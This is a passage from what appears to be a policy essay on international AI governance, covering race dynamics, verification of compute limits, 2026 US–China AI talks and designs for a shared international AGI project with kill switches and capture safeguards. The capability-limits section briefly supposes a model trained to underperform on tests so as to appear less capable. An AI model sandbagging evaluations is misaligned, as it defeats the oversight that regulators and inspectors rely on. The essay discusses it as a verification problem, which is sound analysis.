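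This seems to contradict the RAND result that a large enough loss makes restraint stable. But in the RAND game, the loss also stops affecting a country's choice once a rival has accelerated. The papers differ mainly in where they start. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have yet to choose, while Tan considers a race already under way in which each side expects the other to deploy. Once a race has begun, a limit would have to change that expectation, so it is much easier to introduce one beforehand. For AI powers whose systems obey them, the 40% would have to represent war or misuse.

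Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of a harm that cancels out in their calculations. The Cuban missile crisis led to arms control, but in the nuclear contest neither superpower could win by moving first without great risk to itself.

Tan thinks verification would calm a race early on but could destabilize it near the end. A leader that knows its rival is years behind has time for safety testing, but a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. To prevent this, Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. In the example above, the rush to be first stops only if the loser gets at least 42% of the prize, far more than winners usually give up.

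### What each method can detect

The most thorough study of how to check an AI agreement is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It concludes that in 2025 nobody could reliably verify compliance with rules about the computing inside data centres, but that governments could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. To avoid wishful thinking, it assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover even secret military uses. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let the two countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other.

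The table combines estimates from the Oxford study and from Aarne and Petrie with some judgment about the simpler methods. The times assume that governments want the system to work.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large purchases and large data centres | Old, smuggled and consumer chips | Usable now | Fairly quick for a basic registry |
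| Accounting for use | Computing time that declared work doesn't explain | False descriptions of the work | Declarations usable now, trustworthy meters not ready | Months to years |
| Hardware that attests to workloads | Code or data that breaks the rules | Chips outside the system, flaws in the hardware | Partly available, unproven against the best state hackers | Perhaps months for network devices, several years for new chips |
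| Inspections | Tampering and undeclared equipment | Hidden sites, software that looks ordinary | Usable now where governments allow access | Fairly quick |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites, large power supplies, some secret plans | Small sites, most details of computations | In use | None |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects that insiders know about | Projects with few or loyal staff | Usable now | Fairly quick |

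#### Counting chips and their working hours

Advanced AI needs many specialized chips, which only a few factories make. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that inspectors could follow each chip from production to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats tracking chips as crucial. The registry would be incomplete at first, because companies have already sold many chips without recording where they went. The best consumer graphics cards are another problem, because they are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Aarne and Petrie still think governments could probably exempt consumer cards.

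A registry records where chips are but not what they are doing. To check their use, inspectors would need operators to declare their work, then compare the declarations with the site's capacity. For example, a site with 100,000 chips has three million chip-days available in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs add up to 2.7 million, the missing 300,000 chip-days might have been lost to repairs and idle time, or they might have gone to a secret project. That is as much computing as 3,000 chips can do in 100 days.

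The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar when it checks that countries have not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for verifying limits on AI. Computing is harder to check afterward, though. An inspector can weigh uranium months after a factory has processed it, but a chip that ran a forbidden job last month looks the same as one that didn't, so someone has to record the work while it is happening.

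#### Hardware that reports what it ran

Operators will not want rivals to read those records. The Oxford study's answer relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from a piece of data. A commitment doesn't reveal the data, but if the owner shows the data later, anyone can confirm that it is the same. Checking a training run would take four steps:

1. Hardware in the operator's data centre produces commitments to all the code and data that the chips use.
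2. The operator sends the code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that everything matches the commitments, and then test whether the run followed the rules. The other side can supply secret tests of its own.
4. Only the results leave the neutral data centre.

Some leading AI chips can already produce such commitments through a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data private while it is in use. The alternative is to put new devices on the network cables between chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these devices in as little as several months, partly because they don't require the most advanced manufacturing and rivals could make them together. But they say the cost and difficulty of using the devices at scale are unknown.

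Adding new features to the chips themselves would take several years and might need the cooperation of companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Rapid growth in computing capacity would at least reduce the share held by older chips. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the features, chips without them would make up an eighth of capacity after three years.

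The "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" of Aarne and Petrie would attach a secure processor to each AI chip, which could refuse to run a forbidden job. To catch tampering at the factory, inspectors would take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a country had secretly altered 10,000 devices, the inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. Their chance would be 63% with 1,000 altered devices and 10% with 100. Sampling would therefore work fairly well against large-scale illegal training, which needs many altered chips, but less well against theft, because a thief might need only one altered device to extract a powerful model.

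Chips that enforce the rules also change what happens when an agreement fails. If the hardware only reports violations, every country still has unrestricted chips and can use them immediately, which could start a sudden and dangerous race. If it enforces the rules, a country that finds a way around them can race ahead while its rivals' chips are still restricted.

Someone must also control updates to the rules. Aarne and Petrie would make each set of rules expire, perhaps after as little as a month at first, and would require the major powers to sign the next one. A single power could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Letting some powers extend the old rules would prevent that, but it might allow one of them to keep using the old rules in secret after agreeing to stricter ones.

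#### People and spies

Inspectors can look for undeclared equipment and signs of tampering. They can start before most new hardware is ready, but Harack and colleagues doubt that an important agreement should rest on people alone, since people can be unreliable and may see secrets they shouldn't. The researchers advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would make inspections easier to accept.

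Intelligence agencies can search for sites that a government has not declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups these searches with other methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, and lists ways to evade each one. Even a successful spy is unlikely to be able to monitor everything a rival's computers are doing continuously. Whistleblowers could explain what a suspicious building is for, but there will be fewer of them if AI takes over more of the research.

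Weak methods can be useful together. Suppose a secret project had a 30% chance per year of exposure through missing chips, 30% through intelligence and 20% through a whistleblower. If the three were independent, its chance of exposure in the first year would be 61%. A government that knew the methods well could try to defeat all of them at once, and the chance would then be lower.

### Inspecting a technology that is everywhere

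The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that countries will accept inspections of this kind. They argue that AI is too deeply embedded in civilian life. Battleships had no civilian use, but a hospital, a bank and an air force may use the same chips and similar models. Inspectors could not find a forbidden military project without also learning commercial and military secrets.

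The Oxford study accepts that this conflict between openness and security is the central political problem for some agreements. The neutral data centre is meant to solve it by having a computer inspect the secrets and report only the result to people. The security objection is very strong today, because no government has reason to send its most valuable code to a facility that may have hidden flaws. If such a facility survived years of attacks by both sides' best hackers, the objection would weaken for large data centres but remain strong for weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the ability to verify rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious work.

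Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is a cartel in which the leading AI powers would keep the technology from others without trying to limit one another. Checks could be less intrusive, since each member would mainly need to know whether the others were supplying outsiders. Members would also have a selfish reason to take part, because each new AI power would reduce their influence. Having fewer AI powers would also reduce the risk of one attacking another by mistake.

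A cartel's members would still race each other, so the cartel could keep new competitors out during the settling period but wouldn't end that period. Excluded countries would have reason to build their own chips or steal models, and each member would be tempted to sell to them for money or loyalty. The United States and China would also have to change course. Chinese developers publish some of the best open-weight models, and the United States restricts chip exports to China as it would to an excluded country. It tightened those restrictions just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

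### Why computing limits wear away

Most proposals limit the amount of computing used to train a model, because computing is easier to measure than danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the amount of computing as a proxy for danger. Ideally, governments would approve a potentially dangerous system only after seeing convincing evidence that it was safe, but researchers don't yet know what would count as such evidence.

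The proxy gets worse as algorithms improve. If AI software keeps doubling in efficiency about every six months, the recent pace that Sytsma uses in his model, a training run at a fixed limit could achieve 64 times as much after three years. To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the limit by three-quarters every year, whereas SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. If progress became ten times faster, they would have to make the same cut about every five weeks.

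Lower limits are also harder to check because a forbidden project would fit into ever smaller sites, the same reason cheaper AI would weaken MAIM. Inspectors would have to watch far more places, including many ordinary companies and universities. A country that discovers a much better algorithm could pull ahead without breaking the rules, because a device that counts operations can't measure how well a program uses them.

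Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world. The US government had used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold in 2023, so a ban set at that level would have missed them. Kaplan adds that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing the company uses. If experts misjudge this even for models on public sale, a foreign intelligence agency may struggle to estimate it for secret ones.

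One remedy is to limit what AI can do, regardless of what went into making it. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but only for companies that could show adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

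Kaplan replied four days later. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Companies could also respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without improving its predictions of text.

A limit on capability would not weaken as algorithms improved, and the neutral data centre could check it by testing models on questions the developer had never seen. However, inspectors would need access to the model itself, and a model trained to do badly on tests could appear less capable than it was. The proposal came from companies, and a government could still build a more capable model in secret.

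### The US–China talks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials during trade talks in New York on September 20, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

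President Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House later that week. Each government then published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to both accounts, the two countries have set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and will create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's version reads "in November 2026".

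The accounts also use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese statement still refers to AI. The difference may not matter for a discussion, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty, which would have to define the systems it covered.

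Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Bessent said in New York on November 10 that the countries also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

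Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on November 19. This may count as the promised November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

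Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke against global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

Bessent gave the most specific result on November 20, when he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) has a fuller version of his remarks, in which he says superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The agreement he described is broader than a 2024 statement by Xi and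 President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The promise is also vague, because Bessent's wording doesn't settle whether a cyberattack is a major military action, or whether an officer who approves a thousand targets at once has taken part in the decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a missile battery waited for a person's approval, so the promise falls in the category that the Oxford study considers hardest to verify.

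### Wider agreements

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States and China, the two governments most likely to become AI powers.

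Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes the UN Scientific Advisory Board's study of how outsiders might confirm how a developer trained a system, what it can do and whether anyone tested it properly. A year is enough time to write principles but, by the Oxford study's estimate, probably not enough to build a system that could check compliance inside data centres. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen also make American support unlikely.

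### What could last once there are several AI powers

The incident channel has the best chance of surviving. It works whoever is ahead, reveals only what the sender chooses, and helps both sides avoid a war that neither wants. The nuclear hotline outlasted several changes in the balance of power for similar reasons. But the channel has to be staffed before a crisis by people who know what to report and whom to alert. It can't show either side whether the other is secretly preparing an attack, and a government may not want to admit that it has lost control of something dangerous.

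The promise of human control is much less secure. In a slow conflict, a country gives up little by keeping it. Once AI systems can fight faster than people can follow, a commander who waits for human approval may lose, and each side will suspect that the other no longer waits. The promise might last longest for nuclear weapons, because a country with submarines that can survive an attack doesn't need to fire within minutes.

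Any fixed limit on computing would probably fail within a few years unless the powers revised it often. The equipment for checking limits could outlast the limits. A registry of chips and a trusted neutral data centre would help governments enforce whatever rule they agreed on next, whether it covered training runs, tests of capability or the number of chips each side could use for AI research, and could also support a shared project. Both take years to build, so AI powers that waited until they needed them would go through the most dangerous part of the settling period without them.

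This becomes more urgent as the number of powers grows. In the RAND example with a cost of 25, a country holds back only if it is at least 64% sure that its rival will too. If the same threshold applied to a larger group, a country that was 90% sure that each rival would hold back would still do so with four rivals, since the chance that all four would hold back is 66%. With five rivals the chance falls to 59%, and the country would accelerate. For a limit to hold among six powers, each would have to be about 91.5% sure that each of the others would hold back.

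## A shared international AI project

The powers could build the most capable AI systems together instead of limiting one another's. If a single project produced these systems and no member could take them for itself, the powers would have much less to race for. Governments tried to arrange something like this for atomic energy in 1946 and failed. A smaller group, which did not include the Soviet Union, succeeded with communications satellites in the 1960s.

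### The plan to share the atom

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal proposed an Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have owned all material that could fuel a bomb, because the consultants doubted inspection and policing would be enough, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons plant.

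If only the authority may run uranium plants, finding a national plant is enough to prove a violation. Inspectors don't have to work out whether the plant is secretly serving a weapons program, as they would if countries were allowed to run their own. The authority would also have done its own research. As Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, an agency that only enforced rules would not have known enough to recognize new threats.

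President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints his speech of June 14, which sets out roughly this order:

1. Countries agree on a charter that fixes the authority's powers and the stages of the plan.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
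3. It takes over the dangerous plants, and the United States gives up information and national control as each stage requires.
4. Once the controls and punishments work, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and completes the transfer of its knowledge.

The Soviet Union wanted the last step, eliminating atomic weapons, to come first. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones, the American ambassador reported by telegram (Smith, 1946). According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets also argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others.

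Each order required one side to take most of the risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Splitting an exchange into small steps can reduce the temptation to cheat. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to each side while it lasts, and a side that takes everything the other gives up and then walks out gains 60. In a single exchange, each side would gain more by cheating. If they make the exchange in seven equal steps, cheating on any one step gains less than 9, so both would rather continue. The stages in the Baruch Plan had a similar purpose, but some steps were hard to divide or reverse. The United States could not take back knowledge of how to build a bomb once it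 had shared it, and the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its plants secret again once foreign inspectors knew them.

### The veto and the failure

The Acheson-Lilienthal report deliberately did not discuss punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. Baruch insisted on penalties. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

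Gromyko replied that removing the veto violated the Charter. On December 30, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *1946*, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946). The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks continued without agreement until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test (Wu, *The Baruch Plan*, 1972).

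The Soviet position on inspection softened. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to describe an October 1946 letter in which the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any checking at all. Within a month, Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system.

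Holloway doubts that this shows any wish for a deal. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and that he expected Truman to keep his too. If Gromyko was right, changing the order of the plan's steps would not have saved it.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure to bring atomic weapons under international control "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They find that the American government itself had lost hope by mid-1946. They also warn against drawing too much from one case. The great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, and their interests conflicted more directly. But people had already seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, and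 a shared AI project might have to win support before any comparable disaster.

Even close allies could not rely on a shared project. Britain moved its bomb experts into the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation would continue after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off. The United States, which had hosted the project, kept the technology, and Britain had to recreate it at great expense. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) uses this case to show how little such agreements may be worth once the technology works.

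### Why allies joined Intelsat

The United States had a large lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone. Instead, it founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in poorer countries. The likely alternative, a private monopoly under the telephone company AT&T, would mainly have served rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. Joining the project gave them satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to its technical information and some say in how it was run.

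Votes depended on expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days, so Europe could not block them indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

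The countries reached agreement in only two years, partly because the United States kept the talks small. It avoided the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand one vote each. It also promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended an American company's management of the system.

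Intelsat's satellites covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. MacAskill and Hadshar see Intelsat as proof that countries can share a technology of great commercial and strategic value. They think the United States has an even stronger reason to share AI, because the country depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. The possible gains are also so enormous that even a small share could attract allies.

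But Intelsat shows how a leader can organize its friends, an easier problem than Baruch's. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a small rival network in 1971, and armed forces kept their own satellites. Intelsat also shared its technology freely with members, and by the 1980s regional networks were competing with it. This did little harm with satellites, but an AI project that shared its methods as freely could create new AI powers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought this spread might be impossible to stop, which alone could make the project undesirable.

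### Four designs for AI

The table compares four designs. Its setup times assume that governments already want the project.

| Design | Who controls the AI | Who benefits | What stops a member leaving with it | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspected complex | Nuclear-armed governments jointly | Mainly those governments | Inspectors, and no copies elsewhere | No estimate |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States on most matters, founders jointly on major ones | Shareholders, with 10% set aside for cooperating countries | Encrypted model in several parts, kill switches | About two years at Intelsat's pace |
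| Open global investment | A company and its host government | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | Investors never receive the model, and law protects them from the host | Can start with existing companies |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | An international executive that members can overrule | Members, under quotas that reflect population and need | Off-switches, loss of computing and, as a last resort, missiles | Just over two years at the pace of its European model |

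#### One inspected complex

In one story from the forecast that gives a 58% chance of catastrophe, the nuclear-armed states move all advanced AI development into a single complex of data centres. Inspectors make sure nobody steals the model or secretly gathers power. The states eventually build a superintelligence that serves all their governments.

A single site is the easiest to inspect but also the easiest to seize. Baruch wanted the authority's plants and stockpiles spread around the world. Even after a seizure, he expected up to a year's warning, whereas whoever seized the AI complex would have a working system that day.

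#### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill drafted a treaty for this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the details almost certainly wrong but wants a concrete plan ready in case political feeling changes suddenly. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its permission, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI.

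The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that cooperate, with half divided equally and half divided by population. Other countries and private investors could buy the remaining 23%, but private investors could not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what aims to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

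The second requirement could be all that stops the United States from making major decisions alone. Suppose private investors bought the whole 23%, and neither that stake nor the 10% carried votes. If only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 percentage points, or 78%, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. It would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block a major decision.

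Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The model's weights would be encrypted and divided among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree to put the parts together. This protects a stored copy well but a running model less well, because the chips have to use the weights, and the country hosting those chips might find a way to copy the weights.

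#### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes keeping AGI inside ordinary companies and letting people and governments almost everywhere buy shares. There could be one dominant company or several competing ones. Foreign investors, including rivals, would share in the profits and vote, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government could still block dangerous products but would promise not to seize the company.

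Bostrom argues that property law may bind the United States more firmly than a treaty does. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue. Wealthy Americans who owned shares would also resist a seizure. But the United States has frozen and seized foreign assets in security crises, and a rival worried about its survival might not find a right to compensation very reassuring.

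Widely held shares also don't guarantee widely held control. In Bostrom's example, there are shares that carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

Readers of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on LessWrong also objected that the plan would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors, some of whom may have made the world less safe. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, but governments could add higher taxes on extreme gains. He expects the plan to make China's own projects somewhat less urgent, but does not claim that China would give them up.

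#### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

This 2026 proposal would put most advanced computing under an international organization, at one or a few monitored sites. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the industries of recent enemies under a common executive. Robert Schuman proposed the Community in May 1950, and its institutions were working by August 1952.

The organization would build safe AI and strengthen defenses, and at first it would use its most advanced systems for little else. Members would run approved applications on its computers, and countries would regain more computing power as trust grew. The organization would monitor every exchange between the AI systems and the outside world and share any technology the systems produced.

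The strategy also gives members ways to stop the organization. A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off its computers remotely. If that failed, a well-armed member could destroy the data centres, which would be in remote places to limit deaths. This extends the logic of MAIM to the shared project.

The most controversial part is how the project would begin. The author wants France, Britain and other European countries to build a coalition, strengthen their nuclear forces and warn that they might act against anyone who develops AI on their own past certain limits. The threatened measures would start with pressure such as trade restrictions and could escalate to missile strikes. The author argues that an early warning is safer than a late one, but isn't sure that the approach would do more good than harm. If the warnings failed, Europe would have to back down or attack, and an attack is one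 of the dangers the project was meant to remove.

### Could someone capture it?

A successful project would own the most powerful technology in the world and have no competitor to restrain it. Concentrating the technology in one project would make it easier to inspect, but also more valuable to anyone who seized it. The host country could do so, as could the project's managers or a group of officials who persuaded the AI to obey them.

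Supporters answer that power would concentrate anyway. MacAskill thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is domination by American companies or the US government. He adds that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and the median leader in a group is less likely to want absolute power than a leader picked at random.

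This second argument is strong if the coalition really decides together. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting absolute power, the chance that five or more did would be about 0.1%. But under MacAskill's rules, the United States alone would decide most questions, and the chance that its leader wants absolute power is still 10%. A series of ordinary decisions about staff, security guards and maintenance contracts might give the United States effective control before any major vote.

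Bostrom sees keeping the company separate from the government as a safeguard, because both would have to approve anything the project did. This safeguard would fail if both wanted the same thing, or if the government could threaten the company's directors.

Off-switches are the most direct protection, and their value depends on how many members must agree to use them. Bostrom suggests that data centres should keep running only while enough countries send them coded messages, so that perhaps two-thirds of the countries together could shut them down. The table compares three rules for how many of nine members must agree. It assumes that each member has an independent 5% chance per year of wanting to stop the project for a bad reason, and a 30% chance of siding with whoever captures it.

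| Members needed to stop the project | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that a captured project keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 27% |

A threshold of about a third does well on both counts, which supports the strategy's figure of 30%. But real members would not act independently. Allies of the host might all stay silent, or a hostile bloc might use the switch to extract money. Whoever captured the project might disconnect the switch before members could use it, so members would need to keep testing it.

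The project would also need protection against its own staff. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialized internal audits, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and response plans for stolen weights and internal power grabs. MacAskill's treaty would also forbid the AI to be loyal to any one person or country. This rule may be the best protection against a sudden seizure of power, if members can confirm it is still in force.

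None of these measures makes capture unlikely enough to ignore. But they give the world more protection than it would have against a national project that had already pulled far ahead, in which outsiders might have no vote, switch or inspector.

### When it would end the contest

A shared project can end the settling period only if the powers that might otherwise win the race join it. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and there is a 20% chance that the race ruins both. If the United States has a 60% chance of winning if the race avoids ruin, racing is worth 48 to the United States and 32 to China. A shared project worth the full 100 could give both countries more.

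Under the Intelsat design, the American share of 52 is enough to make joining worthwhile for the United States, but China would do better to race, because all the shares on sale to newcomers add up to only 23. Allies with no realistic chance of winning the race would gladly accept much less than China would, so the design suits an American-led bloc. Even without China, the bloc would have more chips and talent than the United States alone, and MacAskill wants its training runs to be perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. He hopes a big lead would give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments, but China might see that lead as a reason to attack before it grew.

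Beliefs about who would win can also rule out a deal. If the United States thought it had an 80% chance of winning and China thought its own chance was 50%, the United States would demand 64 out of 100 and China 40, so no division could satisfy both. Agreement is easiest while each side is unsure of winning, and the Multi-Sovereign strategy recommends starting early partly for this reason.

The other reason is the time it takes. Two years is quick for a treaty, but the danger would continue until the project opened. Talks among enemies could take much longer, as Baruch's did. The same author expects that, after AGI arrives, a country would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage over nuclear powers. If so, a project governments had already designed could still open in time.

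Even if every country joined, they might still compete over how they use the AI. With equal access, one member could automate its factories faster than the others and later convert them to make weapons. The Multi-Sovereign strategy addresses this by monitoring all use of the AI. Monitoring removes more of the rivalry than joint ownership does, but anyone who took control of the organization would also see everything its members were doing with the AI.

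Some struggle inside the project would be much better than a struggle outside it, but it could still be dangerous. Intelsat's members took four years to agree on a permanent treaty and bring it into force, and during that time none of them could use a communications satellite to conquer the others. An AI project could become powerful enough for conquest while its members were still negotiating. MacAskill's draft gives members up to five years after AGI to agree on permanent terms, with 2045 as the latest date. By then the AI might have made its host too strong to bargain with, so the other members would need working switches and a veto over the AI's aims from the start.
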